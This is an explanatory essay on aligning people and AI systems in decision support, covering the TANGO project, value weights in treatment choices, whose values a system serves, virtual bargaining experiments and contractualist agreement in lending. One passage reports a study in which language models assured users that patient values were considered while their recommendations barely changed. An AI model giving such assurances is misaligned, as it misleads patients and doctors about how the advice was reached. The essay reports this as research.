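# Aligning people and AI systems on values and goals in hybrid decision support, and checking that they are aligned

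## What hybrid decision support is, and what sharing values in it would mean

In hybrid decision support, a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision. For example, a doctor might choose a treatment after reading a program's recommendation, or a loan officer might approve an application after seeing a computed risk score. The person usually makes the final decision, but the program still affects the outcome by influencing which options and risks the person considers.

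Hybrid decision support systems vary in how closely the person and the model work together. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into three families, using the example of an online forum that screens messages for hate speech and signs of self-harm. Under human oversight, a model labels each message and a moderator accepts or rejects the label. Under "learn to abstain", separate software sends each message to either the model or the moderator, who then decides alone, so the two share the workload more than the decision. Under "learn together", the moderator and the model exchange labels, reasons and corrections for as many rounds as they need. Even this yes-or-no task requires a value judgement about how many harmless jokes it is worth flagging to catch one message from a person in danger. The forum may have made that judgement for the moderator when it set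 up the model.

### The TANGO project

One stated aim of TANGO, a European research project running from October 2023 to September 2027, is for people and AI systems to share values. The EU contributes about €7 million, according to *TANGO* by FBK, a research institute in Trento that is a partner in the project. AIODP's *TANGO*, an entry in a European catalogue of AI research, lists the University of Trento as leader of a consortium spanning nine countries.

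According to the project's statement of objectives on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, adoption of AI decision support in high-stakes settings is "minimal, chiefly due to the difficulty of assessing their assumptions, limitations and intentions". To address this, the project proposes decision support in which people and AI systems are "aligned in terms of values and goals", each side's strengths are clear to both, and they reach the best decision together.

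The statement offers no evidence for that claim, and cost, legal liability or inaccuracy could explain low adoption just as well. The word "minimal" is also out of date. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as already serving as patient assistants and triage systems. But if people now use systems whose intentions they cannot assess, the problem TANGO describes has become more pressing, even if it was never the main barrier to adoption.

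TANGO's work has three strands. Psychologists are developing a theory of how people and machines come to understand each other, and of how quick or deliberate thinking affects trust. Computer scientists are building explanations that fit the particular person, since a layperson and an expert need different information. The third strand is a feedback loop in which people correct the model, the model's explanations inform people, and both change over time. In *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, Passerini (TANGO's coordinator), Gema and colleagues (2025) name two goals for this kind of work. One is mutual understanding, and the other is complementarity, where person and machine together decide better than either would alone. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, report that studies rarely find complementarity.

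*It takes two to tango*, CORDIS's report on the project's first 18 months, proposes that a system should explain and defend its decisions in a continuing exchange with the people who use it. The report calls this interactive explainability, and people judge the system by how it responds to questions, challenges and changed assumptions. The project does not ask for full access to the system's inner workings.

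Four trial settings are to put the framework to use:

- support for women during pregnancy and after birth;
- support for surgical teams during operations, for which Surgical Science's *TANGO, An EU Horizon Project* offers a simulator of procedures inside blood vessels;
- credit lending, with both loan officers and applicants as users;
- public policy, where officials design incentives and allocate funds.

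In March 2025 the partners were still designing these trials. Meanwhile, experiments have gone ahead outside the four settings. One is *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions partly funded by TANGO.

### A treatment choice in numbers

Researchers don't agree on what "aligned" means. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that some gave no definition and that the definitions in the rest were "diverse and often shallow". Some researchers mean that person and machine should have matching objective functions (the formulas that score outcomes). Others mean that the norms governing a system should fit people's values, and others state a broad goal without saying how to reach it. McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as an ongoing process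 that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. That seems right as a description of the work involved, but a doctor can't use it to judge whether the recommendation on her screen suits the patient in front of her.

A patient has to choose between two treatments. Treatment A carries a 20% risk of death and a 30% risk of a serious side effect. Treatment B carries a 30% risk of death and a 5% risk of the same side effect. Count a death as a loss of 1 and the side effect as a loss of w, where w is some number between 0 and 1. This w is a value weight: it says how much one kind of harm counts against another. The expected loss of each treatment is then the sum of its risks, each multiplied by how bad the harm is:

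- treatment A: 0.20 + 0.30w
- treatment B: 0.30 + 0.05w

The two are equal when 0.25w = 0.10, that is, when w = 0.4. This is the switching weight, the value weight at which the better option changes from A to B as w increases.

| Value weight w | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.31 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | equal |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.33 | B |

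A machine with w = 0.2 therefore recommends A, while a patient with w = 0.6 is better off with B. If she follows the machine, she loses 0.05 by her own standard, which is as bad for her as a five-percentage-point increase in her risk of death. Neither is mistaken about the medicine, since both use the same four risks and get different answers only because their values of w differ.

The rule works for any pair of this kind:

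switching weight = difference in death risk ÷ difference in side-effect risk

Here that is 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4. The rule applies only when each treatment is better on one count and worse on the other. If one treatment has the lower risk of both death and the side effect, it is the better choice at every positive weight, so values don't affect the choice.

The size of the disagreement also matters. If a patient's weight w is above 0.4, taking A instead of B leaves her worse off by 0.25 × (w − 0.4). At w = 0.41 that is 0.0025, which hardly anyone would notice. So the machine can serve her well in a given choice without matching her weight exactly, as long as its weight is on the same side of the switching weight as hers, or close to hers.

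Real treatment decisions are more complicated than the example because the risks are uncertain and one number cannot capture everything a patient cares about, but conflicts like this one are common. According to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, most algorithms recommend the treatment that best extends life expectancy, whereas some patients prefer the one that minimises pain. In the example's terms, a system that accounts only for survival has w = 0 and will recommend A to everyone.

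Researchers have also begun to estimate such weights from actual choices. Chandak and colleagues wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, and labeled whether each recommendation promoted, violated or did not affect each of four values: the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They gave the cases to 12 language models and 25 physicians, then calculated the weights on the four values that best explained each one's choices. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Eleven of the 12 models gave the same answer to a typical case on all ten attempts, and they were also this consistent on some cases that divided the physicians.

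Most of the models' weights fell within the physicians' range. The worry is that a hospital that installs one model applies the same weights to every patient, whereas a patient who sees several doctors is advised according to several sets of weights. The estimates are somewhat uncertain because they depend on how the cases were tagged, and when other physicians retagged the cases, they agreed with the original tags 70% of the time.

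### Same values, same decisions, accepted terms

With the example in hand, it is possible to separate three things that people mean when they call a person and a machine aligned.

They may mean that the two have the same values. A goal is an outcome that someone pursues in a task, such as the patient's recovery. A value is a standard for ranking outcomes and trading them off. The machine with w = 0.2 and the patient with w = 0.6 both rank no harm best, the side effect worse, and death worst. They still choose differently about the treatment, because under risk the choice depends on how much worse each outcome is. Sharing values in the sense that matters for decisions therefore means sharing the weights, at least roughly.

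They may instead mean that the two recommend the same decisions. This is much easier to check, but it does not imply that their values are the same. A doctor with w = 0.35 and the machine with w = 0.2 both favour A over B. They disagree, however, about another pair, in which treatment C has a 12% risk of death and a 40% risk of the side effect, and treatment D has risks of 18% and 20%. The switching weight is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.3, which lies between their weights, so the machine recommends C while the doctor prefers D. In general, two parties who accept the same risk figures disagree on exactly those pairs whose switching weight falls between their own weights. A long run of agreement may only mean that no such pair has come up.

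Mistaken beliefs can also hide a difference in values. Someone with w = 0.6 who wrongly thinks that B carries a 40% risk of death will choose A, just as the machine does. More generally, Punzi and colleagues note that people and machines may agree "for different, possibly conflicting, reasons", and that the usual performance measures don't detect this because they score only the output, not how the machine arrived at it.

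The inference also fails in the other direction. A machine with the patient's own weight of 0.6 will recommend A if it estimates A's side-effect risk at 20% instead of 30%. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a similar case, in which Alice would put up with chemotherapy if it let her live to see her granddaughter born. A system trained to maximise years of life looks like a good match for her, but it might still recommend palliative care because it estimates that chemotherapy would not give her enough time. Her doctor, Bob, therefore cannot tell from the training objective alone whether to defer to the system. Even if the recommendation fits Alice's values, she cannot tell that from an unexplained output.

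Finally, "aligned" may mean that the machine acts on terms the parties accept. The patient, the doctor and the hospital could agree that the machine will use whatever weight the patient states, and that it will lay out both options without a recommendation when her weight is close to 0.4. Nobody has to change their values for this. But such terms are only useful if the machine keeps to them, and a pilot experiment gives some reason to doubt that it will. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models, since replaced by newer ones, two patient histories, with and without a statement of what the patient cared about. Whenever the statement was included, the output included an assurance that the patient's values had been taken into account. Yet the aggressiveness of the recommended treatment moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale, depending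 on the model. For three of the four models, it failed to move in the expected direction in at least a quarter of the conditions where Basu had predicted a direction. This evidence is thin, because the experiment used only two histories, one run per condition and scores that the models assigned to their own recommendations. Nobody knows how far a recommendation should move, either. But the experiment does show that a model's assurance about the patient's values can't replace checking the recommendation itself.

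### Whose values

TANGO's objective refers to alignment between "humans and machines" without specifying which humans. At least three parties have a stake. The decision-maker is the person the machine advises, such as the doctor or the loan officer. An affected person is someone whose interests the decision helps or harms, such as the patient or the loan applicant. The deployer is the organisation that chooses, configures and pays for the system.

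Sometimes one person fills two of these roles, as when a pregnant woman uses an assistant to make choices about her own care. More often the roles belong to different parties with different weights. Suppose the patient's weight is 0.6, the doctor's is 0.35, and the hospital, which publishes its death rates, has set the machine to use the hospital's own weight of 0.2. The machine shares the hospital's values and recommends the same treatment as the doctor would. It is well aligned by either of those tests, but the patient gets treatment A and is worse off.

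Lending involves still more people. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes credit decisions in which front-desk staff, risk analysts and outside agencies all work with automated models, but the applicant, who has the most to lose from a refusal, does not. Turchi and colleagues ask designers to look beyond the individual user to people who are affected by a decision but have little say in it. A 11 Initiative's *It takes two to tango* describes a plan to involve citizens in TANGO's policy trial, specifically the groups that the policies are likely to affect most.

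The deployer is the easiest party to overlook because it is not present when the system is used. But someone has to set the weights before the doctor sees a recommendation, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* warns of "machine paternalism" when a system carries a narrow or disputed set of values that nobody has made explicit. *TANGO* is by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that handles the project's ethical and legal analysis. It puts the requirement more bluntly than the official objective does, saying that people need guarantees that a system is trying to support them "rather than some undisclosed third party". Testing whether the system agrees with its user is not enough to guarantee this.

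There are five competing views on what to do about the gap between the machine's 0.2 and the patient's 0.6. The first is that partners align by working out what they would agree to if they could negotiate openly. This theory, called virtual bargaining, appears in the project's list of publications on CORDIS. The second is that the machine should apply the agreement that the affected people would reach among themselves. The third, which is more familiar in AI research, is that the machine should learn the decision-maker's weight and stay uncertain about it. The fourth is to keep w out of the machine, so that it reports the risks and people supply the values. The fifth is that agreement cannot replace alignment when the parties differ in power or interests, as a hospital and its patients may. The choice among these views depends on three disputed questions: whether shared values improve joint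 decisions, what test cases and questioning can reveal about a machine's aims, and how anyone could find aims that don't show in a machine's ordinary behavior.

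## The view that partners align by working out what they would agree to

If virtual bargaining works, a doctor and a machine can weigh values differently and still work well together, as long as each does their part of the agreement they would have reached. Nick Chater, Jennifer Misyak, Tigran Melkonyan and Hossam Zeitoun developed the theory at the University of Warwick to explain how people coordinate. Chater later asked what it would take for a machine to do the same, and TANGO has funded some of his recent work.

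The theory suits decision support because the doctor and the machine have little chance to communicate. A program may put a warning beside one patient's name without explaining what it implies about the other patients on the list or how soon the doctor should act. If the doctor's assumptions on these points differ from the programmers', she can misread the warning even though everyone involved wants the same thing for the patient.

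### The regress

Suppose A hands B a copy of her latest book. She may be giving it to him or only showing it to him, and it will be awkward if he thanks her and keeps a copy she wanted back. A has to predict how B will interpret the gesture, but his interpretation depends on what he thinks she intends, and her intention depends on how she thinks he will interpret it, so neither can work out their part first. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, argue that hints don't solve this. A might wave the book casually to suggest a quick look, but that only works if both interpret the wave in the same way, and they face the same circular problem in interpreting it.

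The same circularity arises when two people want the same outcome. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with the Hi–Lo game, in which two players each choose Hi or Lo without communicating. They get $10 each if both choose Hi, $1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ. People overwhelmingly choose Hi, but explaining why is surprisingly hard. Each player should match the other, so neither can work out what to choose without first knowing the other's choice. Caring about the other player doesn't help, since an altruist also needs to know what the other will do.

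Game theorists usually resolve this circularity by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices where neither player could do better by changing only their own. Both players choosing Hi is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing Lo, because a player who switches alone gets nothing instead of $1. The concept therefore allows an outcome that no sensible pair would pick, and theorists have to add another rule to exclude it.

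Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, think that Nash equilibrium can also be blind to good outcomes, and they invented the Boobytrap game to show this. Imagine two gangsters who each own a safe. Each can do nothing, steal from the other, or pay 1 unit to booby-trap his own safe. Slides from Warwick Business School give the payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other does nothing | Other steals | Other sets a trap |
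|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 30, 30 | 10, 40 | 30, 29 |
| **Steal** | 40, 10 | 20, 20 | −100, 9 |
| **Set a trap** | 29, 30 | 9, −100 | 29, 29 |

Without the trap, the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gangster gets more by stealing whatever the other does (40 instead of 30, or 20 instead of 10), so both steal and get 20 each, when they could have had 30. On a standard analysis, the trap makes no difference. Setting it always leaves a gangster 1 unit worse off than doing nothing, so neither sets one, each can foresee that the other won't, and both steal. Mutual theft is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Yet if the gangsters could talk briefly, they would notice that they get 29 each when both set traps, even if they detest each other.

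### How a virtual bargain works

In virtual bargaining, people stop asking "what should I do, given what you will do?" and ask "what would we agree to do?" The steps are easy to follow with two people who are about to carry a table:

1. They start from common knowledge, which is what both know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. Both can see the table, the door and each other.
2. They consider the joint plans available. One takes the left end and the other the right, or the other way round.
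3. They work out which plan both would accept if they discussed it. Here it is probably the one that involves less walking.
4. Each goes to the end which that plan gives them, without a word.

If the third step has no obvious answer, people start talking, though a nod may be enough. The first step can fail when one partner knows something the other doesn't. If only one of them has noticed wet paint on one end of the table, they may settle on different plans, so she has to point it out before they can both take it into account. The imagined negotiation also reflects any inequality that would affect a real one. For example, when a lazy despot and a servant move the table, both know without discussion that the servant will do the extra walking.

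A doctor and a machine could apply these steps to the choice between treatments A and B. The doctor and the machine both know the four risks, and it is common knowledge that the patient hasn't stated her value weight. The machine could recommend A, recommend B, or show both treatments and the switching weight of 0.4. A doctor who could negotiate would probably insist on seeing both treatments, because either recommendation would answer the patient's question for her. A machine that worked this out would show both without being told to, even if its own weight was still 0.2.

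Misyak and Chater define the search for an agreement mathematically. They call a pair of strategies feasible if neither player can gain at the other's expense by departing from it. This is looser than Nash's condition, under which neither player can gain by departing, whether or not the other is harmed. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore feasible, but some feasible pairs are not equilibria. (The definition in *Unwritten rules* is slightly looser still, because it considers only each player's most profitable departure.) The players then pick the feasible pair with the largest Nash product, which is found by multiplying together the two players' gains over the disagreement point, what each gets if they reach no agreement.

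In the Boobytrap game, the disagreement point is mutual theft, which gives each gangster 20. An agreement to do nothing isn't feasible, because a gangster who steals instead gains 10 and the other loses 20. An agreement that both set traps is feasible. Either gangster could gain 1 by not setting his trap, but the other would still get 29, and a gangster who stole would get −100. Under this agreement each gets 9 more than at the disagreement point, so the product of their gains is 81, compared with 0 for mutual theft.

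The gangsters can do slightly better by setting traps only some of the time. Suppose each leaves his safe untrapped with probability p and never steals. Stealing from him then brings in 40p − 100(1 − p) on average, while doing nothing brings in 30. Stealing is worse than doing nothing when p is below 13/14, so each needs to set a trap just over one time in 14. Each then gets about 29.9, and the product rises to almost 99.

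One objection is that each gangster would do better still by secretly never setting his trap. If both reason this way, theft becomes worthwhile again and the agreement collapses. The reply in the slides from Warwick Business School is that Nash's approach assumes people don't trust even themselves to keep their side of a bargain, whereas in virtual bargaining they trust themselves but not necessarily the other party. Virtual bargaining depends heavily on this psychological assumption. A machine could satisfy it more easily than a person, since programmers can build a system to keep to its terms, but the doctor would still need some evidence that they had done so.

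Misyak and Chater tried the game on 18 students, who played for money against a new anonymous partner each time. In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, the students chose the equivalent of stealing 92.5% of the time. In the full Boobytrap game, they did nothing 69.4% of the time, set a trap 21.7% and stole 8.9%. None of the 90 games ended in mutual theft, although the Nash analysis predicts that outcome for all of them.

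The result favours virtual bargaining over the standard analysis, but the sample was small, with 18 people in a single session, and they set traps about three times as often as the best bargain requires. Some players might also pay for a trap because they enjoy seeing a thief punished, without any thought of an agreement. Another possibility is that players choose somewhat haphazardly and occasionally set a trap by mistake, which could be enough to deter others from stealing.

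Misyak and Chater propose ways to tell virtual bargaining apart from spite and haphazard choice. If a coin decides the other player's move, people who are virtually bargaining should set far fewer traps, because there is nobody to make an agreement with, whereas spiteful people should keep setting them. A weaker trap, which leaves the thief with 25 instead of −100, would separate virtual bargaining from haphazard choice. This trap deters theft only if players set it most of the time, as virtual bargaining predicts. Players choosing haphazardly should set it less often than they do nothing, because setting it always pays less, so theft should be the most common choice.

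### A signal that reverses its meaning

In many hybrid systems, the machine has seen the data and the person has to act on a brief signal from it. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) studied a similar division of labour between two people. Players saw three boxes on a screen, each containing either a banana, which was a reward, or a scorpion to be avoided. Only the receiver could open the boxes, using one axe for each. Shadows on the ground showed both players how many bananas and scorpions there were, but only the sender could see inside the boxes. The sender could communicate only by placing one or two tokens on them. Twenty-two students completed 64 rounds each, with a new random partner every time.

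When there was one banana and one token, senders almost always put the token on the banana. With two bananas and one token, marking a banana would get the pair only that one. If the sender marks the scorpion instead, the receiver can collect both bananas from the other two boxes, if the receiver understands. Players who could talk beforehand would surely agree on this, and without talking, senders did it 91% of the time. The same token on the same kind of box meant "open this" in one round and "leave this alone" in another. Marking the scorpion was the most common choice the first time the situation came up, so players did not need to learn the convention gradually.

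Small changes to the situation had large effects. The table shows how often senders marked the scorpion when there were two bananas and one scorpion. In the second, stricter experiment, 16 senders and 16 different receivers took part on separate days and never learned whether they had succeeded.

| What the players had | Marked the scorpion, experiment 1 | Marked the scorpion, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
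| Two tokens, two axes | 2% | 0% |
| One token, two axes | 91% | 56% |
| One token, two axes, receiver can't see the shadows | 48% | 23% |
| One token, one axe | 32% | 38% |

With only one axe, the pair can get at most one banana, so there is little reason to mark the scorpion. The row where a wall hides the shadows is more relevant to AI systems. The sender knows that there are two bananas and can see that the receiver has no way of knowing this. If the sender marks the scorpion, a receiver who thinks there may be only one banana will probably open that box. Senders only partly took this into account and still marked the scorpion about half the time in the first experiment. Misyak and colleagues treat the drop from 91% to 48% as evidence that people reason from common knowledge. That seems right for many of the senders, but the fact that scorpions were still marked 48% of the time suggests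 that people find it hard to set aside what only they know.

Improvised signals were less reliable in the second experiment, where participants did not learn the outcomes. Receivers opened both unmarked boxes on only 45% of the rounds where the reversed signal made sense. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the lack of feedback may not explain the whole difference. Doctors often work without this kind of feedback, because they may not learn for months, if ever, whether they were right to follow a recommendation.

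A hospital program that can put a single flag on a chart listing three drugs raises the same difficulty. If the doctor believes that two of the drugs are safe for this patient, and the program's data show the same, the flag most naturally means "avoid this one". If only one is safe according to both, it most naturally means "use this one". A doctor who doesn't know how many are safe can't tell which is meant. Designers could avoid the problem by having the program display the number of safe drugs next to the flag, which serves the same purpose as pointing at the wet paint.

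### Plans that settle over repeated rounds

In *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans*, Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024) had pairs of strangers play 30 rounds of a game without communicating. In each round, both players chose whether to press a button that took points, typically 2, from the other player. If only one pressed, both also received a bonus of around 5, so the presser typically got 7 and the other got 3. If neither pressed, they got 1 each. If both pressed, they got nothing, or lost a point each in the second experiment.

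The players had to settle who would press. Each had a colour, red or blue, and in most versions of the game they saw a coloured die before each round. The die had no effect on the payoffs, but players could use it to decide who would press, with each pressing only when their own colour came up. They could equally well press only on the other player's colour, or ignore the die and take turns.

In the first experiment, the 118 participants included in the analysis pressed 71.8% of the time when the die showed their own colour, 57.6% when it showed a neutral colour and 44.9% when it showed their partner's. The proportion of pairs in which exactly one player pressed rose from 47.5% in the first round to 67.8% in the last. In the second experiment, 126 participants played a simpler game, and coordination again improved over time.

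To explain this, Le Pargneux and colleagues built a model in which each player keeps a running count of the partner's presses, by colour and by odd or even round. The more often the partner has pressed in a given kind of round, the less likely the player is to do so. The model predicted 67.0% of choices correctly in the first experiment and 73.6% in the second. The best alternative, in which players repeat whatever has been rewarded, predicted 61.5% and 59.7%. But by a standard measure of fit, the agreement model best described only 36 people in the first experiment and 54 in the second, and they have not yet compared it with more sophisticated rivals.

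The model also does not simulate negotiation. It assumes that players have a list of possible agreements and describes how they learn, by trial and error, which one their partner is following. This makes it weaker evidence for virtual bargaining as a theory of the mind, but more encouraging for engineers, because a machine can easily be programmed to keep such counts.

In the second experiment, Le Pargneux and colleagues counted the pairs who kept to matching strategies for at least 24 of the 30 rounds. Nine pairs used the colours and nine took turns. In another 11 pairs, one player always pressed and the other never did, so one got 7 points a round and the other got 3. These pairs were coordinating, and the player with 3 points was still better off than if neither had pressed, but hardly anyone would call the split fair. Something similar could happen in a hospital if the machine's behaviour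 is fixed and only the doctor adapts, because the two would then coordinate on whatever the machine recommends. Their high rate of agreement would look like alignment even if the doctor had given up on changing the machine's recommendations.

### Focal points and team reasoning

Decades earlier, the economist Thomas Schelling had proposed that people coordinate tacitly by choosing focal points, which are options that stand out and that people expect to stand out to others as well. He asked people when and where they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and the most popular answer was midday at Grand Central Station. In *Unwritten rules*, Misyak and colleagues distinguish Schelling's explanation from their own formal theory, which uses only payoffs and ignores how the options look or what people call them.

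This distinction weakens the link between the mathematics and some of the experiments. The colours of the die don't affect the payoffs, so the formal theory can't explain why people pressed on their own colour more than on their partner's. Likewise, with three boxes and one banana, there are six ways to pair the position of the token with the position of the banana. All six convey the same information, but people use the obvious one. Chater argues that negotiators would choose it because it is simple, general and hard to get wrong. This is plausible, but it is very close to saying that the option stands out. The formal theory does make a distinctive prediction in the Boobytrap game, but the evidence there comes from 18 people.

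Another rival to virtual bargaining is team reasoning, in which people ask what would be best for the group and then do their part. The two theories are hard to tell apart when everyone wants the same thing, but they can give different answers when interests conflict. Suppose two players can coordinate on payoffs of 10 and 1 or on payoffs of 5 and 5. A team that maximises its total will choose 10 and 1. Misyak and Chater expect people to choose 5 and 5, because the player who would get 1 would never agree to the alternative, and the Nash product gives the same answer (25 against 10). They also apply their theory to sworn enemies, who are not a team. This is an advantage for decision support, where a doctor and a machine bought by the hospital may not share the same goals.

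### Whether a machine can be such a partner

All of these experiments paired people with people. In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater (2023) thinks that a machine that could take part as an equal is still very far off, partly because nobody has a general theory of bargaining. Psychologists can say that people simulate a negotiation without explaining how negotiations work, but anyone building the machine has to explain that too. Chater suspects that the general problem is as hard as understanding human intelligence as a whole, because status, reputation, precedent and background knowledge can all affect what people agree to.

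Chater may be asking for more than decision support requires. He cites a program by Bundy and colleagues that implements virtual bargaining for the banana-and-scorpion game. Like that game, a system that ranks patients by urgency has few possible signals and a narrow purpose, so its designers might be able to work out the sensible agreements in advance without a general theory.

A further obstacle is a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about the simplest kind of bargain, the sale of one item. Suppose that only the seller knows the lowest price she would accept and only the buyer knows the most he would pay. The seller has a reason to overstate her figure, and the buyer has a reason to understate his, because each wants a better price. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile at all, both parties are free to walk away,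 and no outsider adds money, no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile sale goes through.

For example, suppose each party's true figure is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. They name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In a well-known equilibrium of this game, the seller asks for £25 plus two-thirds of her true figure, and the buyer offers about £8.33 plus two-thirds of his. A seller with a true figure of £40 then asks for £51.67, and a buyer with a true figure of £60 offers £48.33. They don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of £50. The two trade only when the buyer's true figure exceeds the seller's by at least £25.

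If real bargaining fails in such cases, simulating it won't produce an agreement either. How much this matters for decision support depends on whose interests the machine serves. If it serves only the doctor and her patient, neither side has a reason to hide anything, and they only need to coordinate, as in the Hi–Lo game. The theorem becomes relevant when the hospital has set the machine's weights for reasons it doesn't disclose, or when a loan applicant and a bank each have information the other wants.

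The lack of common knowledge may be the hardest of Chater's obstacles to remove. People can assume that they share a great deal with each other because they have similar minds and upbringings, but a machine can't assume this about its users. Extra ability can make the problem worse, because if a machine uses a fact that the doctor doesn't have, or an inference that she wouldn't make, its prediction of what the two would agree to will differ from hers. To be a good partner, it would have to detect this difference and either explain the fact or inference or leave it out of the simulated bargain. TANGO's proposal for interactive explainability could help, since a question and its answer make a fact known to both parties.

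Chater's comments on language models have aged less well, because he relied mainly on GPT-3, a model from 2020 that answered, for instance, that the sun has one eye. Such answers are no guide to the models that hospitals might use in 2026. His deeper objection was that language models reproduce the patterns of human conversation without trying to communicate anything, and he expected this to apply to GPT-4 and later models. But his theory suggests testing whether this difference matters in practice by seeing whether a model can coordinate with a person in a situation new to both.

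Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games where players must coordinate on one of two outcomes but prefer different ones. It coordinated better, including with human players, when the prompt told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The improvement came from predicting the partner, which isn't the same as working out a joint agreement. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the finding may not hold for current models.

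The banana-and-scorpion game would be a more direct test. A language model would play the sender and a person the receiver, with new objects and rules so that the model couldn't rely on descriptions of the original experiment in its training data. The most informative rounds would be those where the receiver can't see how many rewards there are, because a model that marked the scorpion as often in these rounds as in the others would be ignoring the limits of its partner's knowledge. The human senders' 48% would be a fair benchmark, though not a demanding one.

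People seem to hold machines to some of the expectations of conversation. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, found that people judged a product more harshly for missing information when they learned about it through a conversation than when they read about it in a traditional digital format. The effect also appeared in conversations with Google Assistant, a voice assistant. A plausible reason is that people in a conversation wonder why the other party left something out. A doctor who uses a conversational system may therefore draw a conclusion when it doesn't mention a side effect, whether or not the designers intended one.

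Even a machine that passed all these tests might not share the doctor's goals. Chater points out that two enemies playing the banana-and-scorpion game would both know what the token is supposed to mean, and both might expect it to be a lie. Understanding a signal only requires working out what the parties would agree it meant if they were cooperating. A doctor who understands the machine's recommendation would still need some other reason to believe it.

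Virtual bargaining also covers only the parties who take part in the bargain. Misyak and Chater discuss a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum among three people, a second can reject the proposal, and the third has no say. Virtual bargaining predicts that the second player will demand and get more than the third, whereas people who cared only about fair outcomes would split the sum equally. Misyak and Chater cite data from Güth and Van Damme which suggest that fairness plays only a small role in such games. When a doctor and a machine work out what the two of them would agree to, the patient is in the position of the third player.

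## The view that the machine should apply the agreement the affected people would reach

A second view is that the machine should estimate what the patient, the hospital and anyone else with a stake in the decision would agree to among themselves, and recommend that. The parties to the agreement now include the patient but not the machine.

This view comes from contractualism, a family of theories in moral and political philosophy that hold an action acceptable if the people it affects would agree to it under suitable conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose such agreement as a target for AI systems. Their ideal is the agreement that rational people would reach with perfect information and unlimited time. Everyone would join without deception, manipulation or coercion, because they expect to do better than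 under their best alternative.

No system can work out what agreement the affected people would reach on every loan or prescription. The "resource-rational" part of the proposal is that a machine should approximate the agreement and put more effort into cases that deserve it. *Resource-rational contractualism* sets out the underlying psychological theory of how people make moral judgements with limited time and attention.

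### The Nash product in a loan decision

Levine and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of an agreement by the Nash product, which multiplies together the gains of everyone affected. For example, if a bank's system can recommend one of two sets of loan terms, each side's gain is how much better off it would be under those terms than if the bank made no loan.

| Terms | Bank's gain | Applicant's gain | Sum | Product |
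|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

A system that maximises the total gain picks Z, and one that maximises the product of the two gains picks Y. Moving from Z to Y halves the bank's gain but triples the applicant's, and the product rises whenever one side's gain grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks. Maximising the product therefore tends to favour the party who is getting little.

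The product also avoids the need to compare a unit of benefit to a bank with a unit of benefit to an applicant, which nobody knows how to do. If the bank's gains are recorded in units twice as large, they become 4 and 2. The two sums are now tied at 5, but the product is still higher for Y, by 6 to 4.

Terms that would leave either side worse off than having no agreement are not a possible agreement, however much the other side gains. A program that scores terms by multiplying the two sides' gains has to check this separately, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

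### From real negotiation to stored rules

Levine and colleagues describe two ways to approximate the ideal. One simplifies the process, by simulating the negotiation or reusing the result of an earlier one. The other simplifies the content. People who don't want to negotiate every case can agree in advance on how much each person's welfare should count, or on a simple rule. Combining the two gives nine methods, illustrated here with lending:

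| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | The machine simulates | The machine reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Bank and applicant meet and settle terms | Virtual bargaining: it models both sides and works out the terms they would settle on | Precedent: it copies the terms of a similar past loan |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A public body negotiates the weights | Implied valuation: it works out how little an applicant would conclude the bank cares about her | It applies stored weights, such as equal ones |
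| A rule | A legislature negotiates a cap on interest | Universalisation: it asks what would happen if every lender did the same | It applies a stored rule, such as a limit on repayments |

Negotiating a single case in person comes closest to the ideal but takes the most effort. Applying a stored rule takes the least effort but is the least accurate, and it works only while the facts that justified the rule still hold. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If someone throws a New Year's Eve party that every neighbour is invited to and happy with, enforcing the ban defeats its purpose. A system that treated the ban as a stand-in for the neighbours' agreement would allow the party.

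To choose a method, the machine picks the one with the highest value of:

expected Nash product − cost of the method

The resources a method uses include those for computing, storing rules and getting information from people. Suppose a stored rule leads to terms Z, with a product of 8, and uses 1 unit of resources, while simulating the negotiation leads to Y, with a product of 12, and uses 3 units. The rule scores 8 − 1 = 7 and the simulation scores 12 − 3 = 9, so the simulation is worth running. If the simulation reached Y only half the time and Z otherwise, its expected product would be 10 and both methods would score 7.

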